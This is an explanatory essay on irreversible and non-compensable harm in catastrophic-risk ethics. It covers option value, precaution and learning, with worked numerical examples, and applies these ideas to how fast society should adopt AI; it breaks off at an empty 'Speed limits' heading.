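# Irreversible and Non-Compensable Harm in the Ethics of Catastrophic Risk

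## What makes a harm irreversible or impossible to compensate

Some harms cannot be repaired, and some leave victims whom no payment can fully compensate. Moral philosophers, lawyers and environmental economists have treated such harms as special. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Courts sometimes halt a project in advance because money would not remedy the injury afterwards. Writers on catastrophic risk distinguish human extinction from other disasters, partly because nobody recovers from it. These practices raise the ethical question of whether a harm's permanence, or the impossibility of compensating for it, is a reason to treat it more strictly than its size and probability alone would justify.

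In *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, Westeren (2025) imagines a householder with a few minutes to escape a fire, who saves the family cat and a late grandmother's necklace and leaves behind a television and a rug worth far more money. In a variation on this case, the necklace and the television are each worth £900, the fire destroys both, and the insurer pays for both. The payment fully makes up for the loss of the television, because the householder can buy the same one again, but the £900 for the necklace still leaves the householder without anything the grandmother wore.

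Most people would save the necklace first, and many would think that a careless neighbour who started the fire did something worse in destroying it. The £900 figure may understate what the necklace was worth to its owner, in which case the size of the harm is enough to explain the judgement. Alternatively, a loss that nobody can repair may call for more care than a repairable loss of the same size.

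### Is every loss irreversible?

Choosing between those explanations requires knowing what "irreversible" means, and one argument holds that it means nothing useful. Because time runs one way, every act rules something out for good. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can never get the afternoon back, and that if a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, nobody will ever have that oil during those years. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, so the word cannot pick out the losses that deserve special care. But if we assume unlimited money, energy and time, people could rebuild a great deal, and almost nothing counts as irreversible.

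Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, replies that a sensible conception of irreversibility avoids the charge of emptiness. The general approach is to ask whether what mattered can be restored, rather than whether the past can return. An irreversible harm is then a loss where nobody can restore the earlier state at any feasible cost within a time that matters to those affected. Jones's tennis does not count as irreversible, because Jones can work tomorrow and nothing of importance is missing.

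Whether a loss is reversible depends on what mattered about the thing lost. Uniqueness alone is not enough to make a loss matter, since every snowflake is unique and people don't grieve over them. Westeren, drawing partly on Spiekermann, concludes that an account of irreplaceable things should consider the properties people value rather than all of a thing's properties. Gerard Manley Hopkins, for example, wrote a lament for the felled poplars at Binsey, near Oxford, as if the loss were permanent. People have replanted them twice since, and tall poplars grow by the river today. We can no longer ask Hopkins what mattered to him, but the loss was reversible if it was a riverbank with poplars and irreversible if it was those particular trees.

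The timescale of irreversibility also needs careful definition. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 scientific articles that make substantive use of these terms and found that about three quarters do not explicitly define them. They distinguish a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible on some timescale of human concern, from a categorical sense, in which no reversal is possible, as with extinction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has used two different relative definitions. Its fifth assessment compared the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to reach the damaged state. Taken alone, that comparison would make the loss of a forest irreversible if it burned in an afternoon and grew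 back in sixty years. The sixth assessment compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest", so the same loss is irreversible over a decade but reversible over two centuries. Both definitions count only recovery by natural processes, which is too narrow for ethics because it matters a good deal whether people can repair the damage.

Judging whether a harm is irreversible requires choosing a timescale, and that choice has moral implications. Buhr and colleagues mention two influential studies of climate tipping points that separate a political horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They also warn that calling ice loss reversible because the ice may eventually return over geological time treats the species that die out in the meantime as dispensable.

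Cost and feasibility also come in degrees. Sunstein suggests that there may be a continuum: people can often return developed land to its original state, but sometimes this is prohibitively expensive, and sometimes it is impossible. Feasibility also depends on who has to do the restoring. A national library might save a flooded archive by freeze-drying it, while a poor parish that can't afford to do so would lose the same archive. This answer to the emptiness objection therefore makes the distinction between reversible and irreversible harm vague and dependent on people's means. Death and extinction are still clearly irreversible on any timescale.

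### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Knowing which losses are irreversible does not yet tell anyone why they should mind. Sunstein finds two quite different concerns under the one word.

One account of irreversibility comes from economics. A person who is not at all sure they want another child may still go to great lengths to keep the possibility. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra worth of an act that leaves a later choice open when useful information may arrive first. A regulator who does not yet know how bad a pollutant is has a similar reason to pay something now to keep the ability to stop the damage later. This reasoning does not always favour precaution, because the money firms spend on cleaner equipment usually cannot be recovered either.

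The other concern comes from environmental ethics. People who mourn a species mean that it was a different kind of good from money and that nothing else can substitute for it, not just that it was valuable and would be expensive to replace. Sunstein cautions that a unique good is not necessarily infinitely valuable, and people trade such goods against others all the time. For example, they will pay a certain amount to protect a beach, and no more. He concedes that this conception does not point to any particular policy. It implies that decision-makers should recognize what kind of thing they are giving up, but leaves open how much they should sacrifice to keep it.

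The two concerns, flexibility and uniqueness, can occur separately. A company that spends its budget on an advertising campaign loses flexibility but nothing unique. If officials already know everything they will ever know about a valley and the one species of frog that lives there, waiting has no option value, but flooding the valley would still destroy something without a substitute. Sunstein associates climate change chiefly with flexibility and the extinction of species with uniqueness. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) applies both ideas to public health, with examples that include the overuse of antibiotics and avian flu.

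Spiekermann gives three reasons for avoiding some, but not all, irreversible losses. First, it is prudent to keep options open under uncertainty. Second, people have reason to care that certain goods survive beyond their own lives. Third, present generations may owe it to future ones not to destroy certain things, although Spiekermann admits that such duties are hard to spell out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* treats whether living people have any duties of justice to future people as one of its central questions.

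None of these reasons treats irreversibility as bad in itself. In an earlier talk, *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) asked why people worry about losing the Great Barrier Reef but much less about filling in a local pond, which may be just as impossible to get back. The difference must depend on what is lost, and so on some view of what future people will have reason to value. That view is hard to form because nobody knows what conceptions of a good life they will hold. Spiekermann treats this ignorance as a reason for caution, because an irreversible loss narrows future people's choices.

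### Undoing, compensating and learning

Irreversibility concerns whether anyone can restore what was there. Two other properties often accompany it, and writers tend to conflate them. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier position, "or if something can be done, it is not enough". But restoring the earlier position is different from doing enough for the victim.

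Full compensation is a benefit that leaves the victim no worse off than if the harm had never happened. A harm is non-compensable when no available benefit to the victim would achieve this. Westeren borrows the philosopher Adam Slavny's distinction between negating a loss, which puts the victim in the same position as if it had not occurred, and counterbalancing it, which makes the victim as well off by other means. Full compensation requires only counterbalancing, so the loss of the necklace may be compensable even though nobody can negate it.

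Westeren rejects the view that, because there is only one kind of value, a large enough sum of money can always compensate for a loss. An heirloom has a history with its owner that a perfect replica would lack, so even a thing that people value only for its properties can be irreplaceable. This argument convincingly shows that no copy can replace the heirloom, but not that nothing else would leave the owner as well off. To support that further claim, Westeren draws on Joseph Raz's account of friendship and suggests that part of the value of some relationships may lie in refusing to put a price on them. *Loss and Damage from Climate Change* gives a practical example, in which a fishing community might receive money to take up farming at a similar income. The money offsets the loss only if the people concerned see the new life as about as good as the old one.

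People who suffer a loss can often learn what went wrong and do better next time, which is how engineers and doctors improve. They can't do this if nobody can discover the cause or if there is no next time.

Three cases show that these properties can occur separately. In the first, a contractor misreads a boundary and fells an orchard of eighty-year-old pear trees. Replanting cannot restore it within the owner's lifetime. But the owner valued the orchard for its income and was about to sell it. The contractor pays the full price and the costs of the dispute, and the owner feels fully compensated. The contractor checks maps from then on. This harm is irreversible but has none of the other properties.

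In another case, a court imprisons an innocent woman at 28 and frees her at 45. The state can restore her liberty and clear her name, and judges can learn to distrust the kind of evidence that convicted her. Yet it is hard to think of a sum that would leave her no worse off than if she had spent those years at home. Her imprisonment ended, but she cannot get back what she missed during it, so on one description the seventeen years are themselves an irreversible loss. If people could undo a harm completely, including everything the victim missed in the meantime, there would be nothing left to compensate. A non-compensable harm therefore always contains something that nobody can restore, but an irreversible harm can still be compensable, as the orchard shows.

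The inability to learn is harder to find on its own, so the example is somewhat contrived. Suppose a family firm spends its savings on a specialised plant, the only one it will ever build, and learns a month later that the market has vanished. A state guarantee then refunds the full amount. Since the firm lost only money, the refund both restores its position and compensates it. But the lesson came too late for the only decision it could have improved. Nobody would be very troubled by this, which suggests that the inability to learn becomes serious mainly when the loss itself is grave.

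These distinctions also matter for policy. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, discusses a proposal to dam the North Sea at both ends and turn it into a freshwater lake, which would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas. The change would be irreversible whether it was good or bad. Doorn argues that irreversible consequences are less worrying when people can compensate for them or when they open new opportunities, and more worrying when they limit what later generations can do. The lake would provide new livelihoods for some people, while others would lose their living from the sea. If the main migratory bird routes disappeared, people born afterwards might never know what they had missed, but Doorn denies that their contentment would make the loss acceptable.

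### Catastrophes and the people they affect

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills or ruins a large share of humanity, whether or not recovery follows. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A plague from which the survivors rebuild would therefore be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Human extinction has all three properties, because nobody can reverse it and nobody remains to receive compensation or to learn from it.

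How bad an irreversible harm would be depends partly on whose loss counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who would exist anyway. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no existing person, for example because good lives never begin. Compensation fits the person-affecting view easily because it always goes to a victim. It is much less clear what compensation could mean for people who never exist.

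### A further reason, or a larger harm?

One explanation of why irreversibility matters is only that it makes a harm worse. Sunstein grants that pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, and that the permanence of death is part of the reason. On this explanation, irreversibility matters little when the harm is trivial. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. Sunstein thinks this explanation is incomplete, because a decision-maker who expects to learn more has a separate reason to keep a choice open.

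Westeren goes further and holds that irreplaceable value gives an additional reason for preservation, even if the irreplaceable thing is worth no more than the replaceable one. A very valuable replaceable thing can still outweigh this reason. Westeren argues that the value of a replaceable thing can come back after the thing is destroyed, whereas the value of an irreplaceable thing is lost with it. A sceptic will answer that the difference is only in the size of the loss. A permanent loss is bigger than one that lasts a week, and adding up the harm over time already accounts for this.

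One way to test this disagreement is to compare two risks that are equal in size and probability, only one of which threatens something that nobody could restore, pay for or learn from. The size of a harm here covers everything that makes it worse, including how long it lasts, the grief it causes and the goods it prevents. If there is no reason to treat the two risks differently, a special rule against irreversible risks counts the same harm twice. If there is a reason, a planner who multiplies size by probability will sometimes choose wrongly, even with perfect estimates.

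## Why it can pay to keep a choice open

Economists have shown how a planner with perfect estimates can still make the wrong decision about an irreversible act. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) imagined a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for wilderness recreation or open to clear-cut logging. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, the authorities could act now or later. They did not know how much the standing forest would be worth but expected to learn more over time, and they could not restore the forest once it was destroyed.

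An analyst in this position will often take the average of the forest's possible values, weighted by probability, and use only that average from then on. Arrow and Fisher began from a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain. Henry proved that replacing uncertain payoffs with their averages leads to irreversible choices more often than is best. This can happen even when the averages are accurate, because the analyst takes them before allowing for what people will do once they know more.

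### A worked example

Suppose a port authority wants to build a dock on a salt marsh. The dock would earn £10 million in its first few years. Its later results depend on whether the marsh is the main nursery for the bay's fish, which biologists are already studying. There is a 70% chance that it is not, in which case the dock earns a further £100 million. There is a 30% chance that it is, in which case the fishery collapses and the net loss, after counting the dock's later earnings, is £150 million. Nobody can restore the marsh once the dock is built. If the authority waits, it gives up the first £10 million but can still build afterwards and get the same later results.

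The later years are worth £25 million on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150), so building now is worth £35 million. An analyst who works only with averages sees no reason to wait, because building later is worth only £25 million.

But an authority that waits for the biologists' findings can still decide not to build. If the marsh is not a nursery, the authority builds and gains £100 million. If it is a nursery, the authority leaves the site alone and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 100, or £70 million, twice as much as building now. The option value is what learning adds for an authority that has waited, which is 70 − 25, or £45 million. This equals 0.3 × 150, the expected loss the authority avoids because it can turn the project down. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, derive the same result for any choice of this form in which the project looks worthwhile on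 average.

If the biologists don't finish in time, the authority knows no more than it did at the start and builds because the average payoff favours it. With a chance *q* that they settle the question in time, waiting is worth 25 + 45*q*, which is more than 35 when *q* is above 10/45, or about 22%. It can therefore make sense to wait for research that will probably not finish in time. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the general rule that investing makes sense only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here deferring costs 10 and the information is worth 45*q*.

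If the dock were instead a floating one that the authority could tow away, and the marsh would then recover immediately at no cost, the authority should build at once, collect its £10 million, and remove the dock if the biologists bring bad news. That plan is worth £80 million, compared with £70 million for waiting. The authority no longer gains anything by delay, although the uncertainty and the loss from leaving the dock in place are the same as before. Building now was worth only £35 million when the dock was permanent. The difference is again £45 million, because it is the cost of making a choice that the authority cannot reverse.

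### The general formula

The economist Michael Hanemann put Arrow and Fisher's idea into a simple form, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out. Let B(0) be the later benefit if the land stays as it is and B(1) the later benefit if somebody develops it. Both depend on facts that nobody knows yet. E stands for the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and max for the larger of two amounts. Then:

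Option value = E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

The first term is the average of the best results available in each possible case. The second is the best average result that a single choice can give across all the cases. For the dock, these are 70 and 25. The first term can never be smaller than the second, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them and do what they would have done anyway. The two are equal when no possible finding would change the choice. If the worst possible finding about the marsh meant a gain of 20 from building instead of a loss of 150, the authority would build in either case, and the biologists' report would have no value for this decision.

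Arrow and Fisher called this quantity "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept, option value, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has not yet built. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) point out in *Option Value* that it can therefore exceed the information's value to the decision as a whole. An authority that cannot learn more should build now and get £35 million, while one that is sure to learn should wait and get £70 million. It should pay at most £35 million for the biologists' study, rather than the quasi-option value of £45 million, because waiting also gives up £10 million of early income.

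Hanemann's formula covers a choice between building everything and building nothing. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need changing when people can develop part of a site.

### When waiting is worth it

Business investment raises the same problem. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck describe a firm considering whether to build a widget factory. The price of widgets will rise or fall next year and then stay where it is. Their argument for waiting applies when the firm cannot fully recover its money, does not know what the factory will earn, and has some freedom over when to build. Such a firm is like the holder of a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building uses up the option, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss among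 the costs of the factory. In the earlier *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), Pindyck argues that most investment spending is largely irreversible and that firms can usually delay it.

Each condition matters in the dock example. If everyone already knew that the marsh was not a nursery, the authority would lose £10 million by waiting and gain nothing. If a rival port would take the trade unless the authority committed itself today, the choice would be between £35 million and nothing, and the authority should build. The floating dock shows what happens without irreversibility. Waiting must also bring new information, a requirement that Dixit and Pindyck build into their example and that an OECD chapter on cost–benefit analysis states explicitly. A planner who will know no more in ten years than now has no reason of this kind to wait.

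Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's measure of option value was equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's. Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?* that the two differ, following an earlier correction by other economists. Dixit and Pindyck measure how much the decision-maker gains from being free to wait, compared with having to choose between now and never. For the dock, that gain is 70 − 35, or £35 million, while Arrow and Fisher's measure, the quasi-option value, is £45 million.

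The difference affects the decision rule. Traeger shows that building now is the better choice only if its value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of building later without having learned anything, which is £25 million here. If the dock's first years brought in £25 million instead of £10 million, building now would be worth £50 million. That is more than the quasi-option value of £45 million, but waiting would still be worth £70 million.

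### Estimates and experiments

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) applied the formula to a case they describe as partly realistic and partly hypothetical. In the 1970s, a search high in the Sierra de Manantlán, in the Mexican state of Jalisco, found a wild perennial relative of maize that is immune to several of the crop's major viruses. If a farmer had already replaced it with a modern hybrid, plant breeders would have lost the chance to use it. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving the site had a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and that developing it had a 90% chance, up to $7 billion.

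On these assumptions, the expected future benefit of development was $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion expected from preservation, but the option value was still $328 million. Development was therefore justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas an analyst who used averages would have required no margin. The figures depend on assumed probabilities, and Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", since people had already found the plant. The figures are therefore better evidence that the correction can matter than of what a mountainside is worth. Even with the correction, a large enough immediate gain would have justified development.

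People seem to respond to the prospect of learning, at least in the laboratory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) gave subjects a portfolio choice followed by an investment decision, and varied how much information they could expect in between. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will commit less today. In practice, however, Fisher writes that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, have simply used expected values.

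### Precaution as the purchase of an option

An investor may buy land with gold under it even though mining costs more than the gold is worth, because the purchase secures the right to mine if costs fall. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) applies this reasoning to public policy through the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, which can be any precaution that keeps the harm preventable.

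Sunstein's main example is climate change, and he discusses a proposal by the American judge Richard Posner. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so a government that does nothing until the science is settled may lose the chance to stop the warming cheaply. Posner treats modest cuts in emissions now as the purchase of an option to slow or stop the warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein calls this "act, then learn". Unlike the authority in the dock example, which keeps its choice open by doing nothing, a government here has to act to keep its choice open. Option value therefore generally favours neither inaction nor precaution.

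Environmental assessment can also be a way of paying to keep a choice open. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's effects, including any irreversible commitment of resources. These studies are often slow and expensive. Sunstein notes that courts insist on having them early enough to influence the decision. This is sensible on the option theory, because a study has no option value if it arrives after construction has begun.

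Sunstein speaks of an "irreversibility premium" and leaves the amount regulators should pay to the details of the case, but the dock example suggests how to calculate it. Suppose the authority has to pay rent to keep the site available while the biologists work. In £ million, waiting is worth 25 + 45*q* before rent and building now is worth 35, so the authority should pay at most 45*q* − 10. That is £35 million if the biologists are certain to finish and £12.5 million if their chance is one in two. If their chance is below about 22%, the authority should pay nothing. Someone who wants a large premium therefore has to argue both that the possible harm is terrible and that useful information is likely to arrive in time.

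Sunstein's short statement of the principle mentions missing information but not any prospect of finding it. Regulators who followed it literally would pay to keep options open even when they could never learn enough to use them wisely. In the later essay on irreversible environmental harm, Sunstein adds the missing condition, recommending flexibility if better information will emerge and the flexible approach is not too costly.

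A second difficulty, which is harder to remove, is that Sunstein means the principle to cover cases in which nobody can assign probabilities, but the formula needs them. Suppose experts will say only that the chance of the marsh being a nursery is between 5% and 40%. Even if the biologists are certain to finish, at 5% the authority should pay nothing to wait, because building now is worth slightly more than waiting. At 40% it should pay up to £50 million. Regulators can still use the principle to decide what to look for in such a case, but the premium they settle on will depend mostly on a guess.

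### Does option value justify stricter treatment?

The calculation does not depend on a dislike of risk. A risk-neutral person, who is indifferent between £50 and an even chance of £100 or nothing, would accept every figure for the dock. Henry's proof covers risk-neutral decision-makers, and Fisher measures benefits in money specifically to show that option value does not come from risk aversion. The calculation also gives no special moral weight to permanent losses, so a loss of £150 million counts for exactly one and a half times as much as a gain of £100 million.

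Arrow and Fisher thought that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an act but does not rule it out. People should then weigh the lowered benefits against the costs "in the usual way". If the dock's first years brought in £60 million, building now would be worth £85 million and waiting £70 million, so the authority should build, even though this would destroy the marsh for good and the option value would still be £45 million. The economist Myrick Freeman argued that option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied in their 1985 paper that Freeman had confused it with the net advantage of waiting, which is −£15 million in this version of the example.

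They did agree with Freeman that option value results from a properly structured analysis and should not be added to one. Arrow and Fisher had introduced it as a correction, a kind of notional tax on development, for analysts who ignore the prospect of learning. Such an analyst values building the original dock at 35 and waiting at 25. Subtracting 45 from the value of building leaves −10, so waiting correctly comes out ahead by 35. An analyst who has already worked out that waiting is worth 70 needs no correction. Adding another 45 for option value would make waiting appear to be worth 115, and the authority would refuse to build even the dock that brings in £60 million at the start.

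This largely answers whether two risks of equal size and probability deserve different treatment when only one is irreversible. The permanent dock and the floating dock each carry a 30% chance of a £150 million loss if they stay where they are, but the authority would move the floating dock, so its expected loss is smaller. A planner who allows for this gets 35 for one and 80 for the other, which accounts for the whole difference between them. On this argument, planners should treat irreversible risks more strictly only if they have left later choices out of their estimates.

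Many planners do leave them out, which is a reasonable argument for a precautionary rule. An agency that knows its staff work with averages may do better to require an extra margin before any irreversible project than to hope for a perfect analysis each time. But this justification is practical, and it does not apply where the staff already do the calculation correctly or have nothing to learn by waiting.

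The argument also applies regardless of what kind of thing is at stake. The same formula covers a redwood forest and a widget factory, and an irrevocable law protecting the redwoods would give up an option too. Some people use option value to argue for reducing existential risk, as Maresca notes in *Option Value, an Introductory Guide* (2020), but the formula applies to humanity's future in the same way as to any other set of choices. Where officials have nothing left to learn, as with the valley and its one species of frog, leaving the valley alone has no option value, so an argument for hesitating before flooding it needs a different basis.

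## Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The case for delaying the dock depended on two features. Only building was irreversible, so the authority kept both options open by waiting, and the biologists could study the marsh without anyone building on it. Many real decisions lack one of these features. Spending on precautions can also be irreversible, and people discover some harms only by using the thing that causes them. The prospect of learning can then be a reason to take fewer precautions now, or to start early on a small scale.

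### Precautions that nobody can undo

Suppose a town finds an unfamiliar chemical in its river that has a 30% chance of being harmful. A filter costs £20 million and has no resale value. Without it, a harmful chemical would do £100 million of damage over the coming decades, including £12 million in the next five years. If nobody will ever find out whether the chemical is harmful, the town should buy the filter at once, because £20 million is less than the expected damage of £30 million. But if toxicologists will settle the question in five years, the town should wait and buy the filter only if the chemical proves harmful. Its expected cost is then 0.3 × (20 + 12), or £9.6 million.

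Here the prospect of better information leads to less precaution now, because the town cannot undo the purchase of the filter. If the town could return the filter for a full refund, it should install it today and send it back if the chemical proves harmless. If £60 million of the damage came in the first five years, waiting would cost £24 million on average, so the town should buy the filter immediately even without a refund.

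Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, in the gases that accumulate and in the money spent on cutting them. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the resulting tension. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves a waste. Saphores and Carr find no simple rule when uncertainty is small, but conclude that society should curb emissions at once when uncertainty is large enough. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it is easier to reverse.

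### When better information favours flexibility

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's conclusion is most secure when the choice is all or nothing. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a short proof for that case. Information is useful only to someone who can still act on it, so expecting more of it never makes an irrevocable choice more attractive. The effect of expecting more information is harder to determine when people can choose how much to do.

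In Epstein's general problem, someone makes a first choice, receives a message about the state of the world, makes a second choice and then learns the true state. Epstein compares two versions that begin with the same uncertainty and differ only in how informative the message is. The effect of better information depends on how much one more unit of the first choice would be worth later under each belief the person might then hold. If this value is convex in those beliefs (its average across any two beliefs is at least as high as its value at the belief midway between them), better information raises the best first choice. If the value is concave, better information lowers the best first choice, and if it is neither, the effect can go either way.

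In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. Suppose that keeping one more acre as farmland is worth 10 more than paving it if farms prove valuable and 6 less if highways do, with the two cases equally likely. A planner who learns nothing will keep the acre and expect an average gain of 2. A planner who learns which is valuable will keep the acre in the first case and pave it in the second, for an average gain of 5. The unpaved acre is worth more to the planner who expects to learn, so that planner should pave less today.

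With savings, the effect can go the other way. In another of Epstein's models, a person spreads their wealth over three periods. Whatever they spend now is gone for good, and they will later invest the rest at a return they do not yet know. Advance information about the return makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more. It also makes the person better off overall, so they have less reason to worry about the future and more reason to spend today. Which effect is stronger depends on their relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. They save more than they would without the information if it is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

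Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, and they derive a different sufficient condition. One complication is that today's emissions restrict later governments only if those governments will want less carbon in the air than they can achieve by ceasing to emit. In a working paper with the same title, Ulph and Ulph also added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, governments that expected better information should cut emissions less today than governments that did not. This result comes from one model from 1994, so it is more useful as a counterexample than as advice on emissions.

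*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper, suggests that economists may have overstated the exceptions. According to the paper, the prospect of learning always favours flexibility if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

The economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich have applied these ideas to the precautionary principle. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), which they wrote with Bruno Jullien, studies a product that may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage will be. It finds that the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only under a condition on how people's prudence, their tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, compares with their dislike of risk. Gollier and Treich's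 *Option Value and Precaution* concludes that the general advice to preserve more flexibility under more uncertainty has a "weak economic basis", because other effects can work against the irreversibility effect. Their *Precautionary principle* names prudence and aversion to ambiguity, the dislike of not knowing the odds, as two further effects that may support precaution. The economic case for precaution therefore depends on people's preferences as well as on whether the harm is permanent.

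### Learning from a pilot

People can sometimes get the information they need by acting. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems 2014) points out that cutting emissions generates evidence about what drives warming. It is replying to climate sceptics, who often argue that governments should not cut emissions until scientists know the causes. Raising emissions would generate evidence too, but nobody could reverse the increase. In this case people can learn by taking the cautious option. More often, they can learn only by doing the risky thing, and they must decide how much of it to do.

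Suppose the biologists cannot tell whether the marsh is the bay's main nursery without seeing the effects of a working dock. Building the whole dock now is worth £35 million, as before. The authority could instead build a tenth of it, which would earn £1 million immediately and show within a few years whether the fish are being harmed. If they are, the authority would stop; otherwise, it would build the rest and receive the full £100 million in later benefits. If harm is proportional to the size of the dock, stopping at a tenth would limit the loss to £15 million instead of £150 million. This pilot is worth £66.5 million (1 + 70 − 4.5), nearly twice as much as full building. It would also be better than waiting for the biologists, unless they had more than about a 92% chance of finishing in time.

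Now suppose the danger is a foreign crab that eats young fish and arrives on ships' hulls. A single berth is enough to let it in, so a dock of any size could cause the full £150 million loss. The pilot is then worth only £26 million (1 + 70 − 45), because the authority takes the whole risk for a tenth of the early income. A pilot that does some harm is still better than full building as long as it would do less than 80% of the full harm.

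A pilot must also reveal something about the full project. Tewari (2026) argues in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* that "start small" is incomplete advice for companies adopting AI unless what they learn from a small start carries over to the full system. If the harm is again proportional to size, but a small dock on a nursery causes visible damage only with probability *s*, the pilot is worth 26 + 40.5*s*. It beats building everything now only when *s* is above about 22%, which is also the chance of success the biologists needed to make waiting worthwhile.

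### Slow adoption and early adoption

Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree mainly about where information about its risks comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A "disaster" may occur, in which the new technology proves to have many harmful uses and some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one is ever to occur. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so the caution has the same source as the port authority's.

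Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance of disaster. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot return to the old one. Their formula implies that the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay loses relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only if damages exceed what the technology produces. In sectors with smaller damages, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

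Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. They defend this assumption by pointing out that people may gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave the study of deliberate experiments to future work.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that learning comes from use. In a two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of adoption in that period. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. A planner who thinks there is a 35% chance of harm expects to lose 0.05 by adopting it for one period, and should refuse if there is nothing to learn. If adoption is reversible, the same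 planner should adopt fully at once, because full use reveals whether the technology is harmful. The expected gain in the second period is then 0.65, far more than the expected loss of 0.05 in the first.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner cannot undo it after seeing what the experiment reveals. A mildly pessimistic planner should still adopt in part to find out whether to go further. A mildly optimistic one, who would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, should also adopt only in part. With the figures above and no discounting, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 35% should start at a little under half of full adoption, and one who puts it at 30% at a little over half. Gans calls the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning". Such learning never speeds up adoption, and slows it only when adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic.

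Neither assumption fits every harm. Gans notes that testing before release is common for drugs and building materials, but expects it to be less reliable when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, a trial of AI in schools might detect a loss of motivation among students but miss the new ways of learning that develop later. Real-world use is not always more informative either. On Gans's assumption, a one-tenth dock would have only a 10% chance of exposing the danger to the fishery, and the pilot would be worth about £30 million, less than building the whole dock now. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use any trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

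### Speed limits

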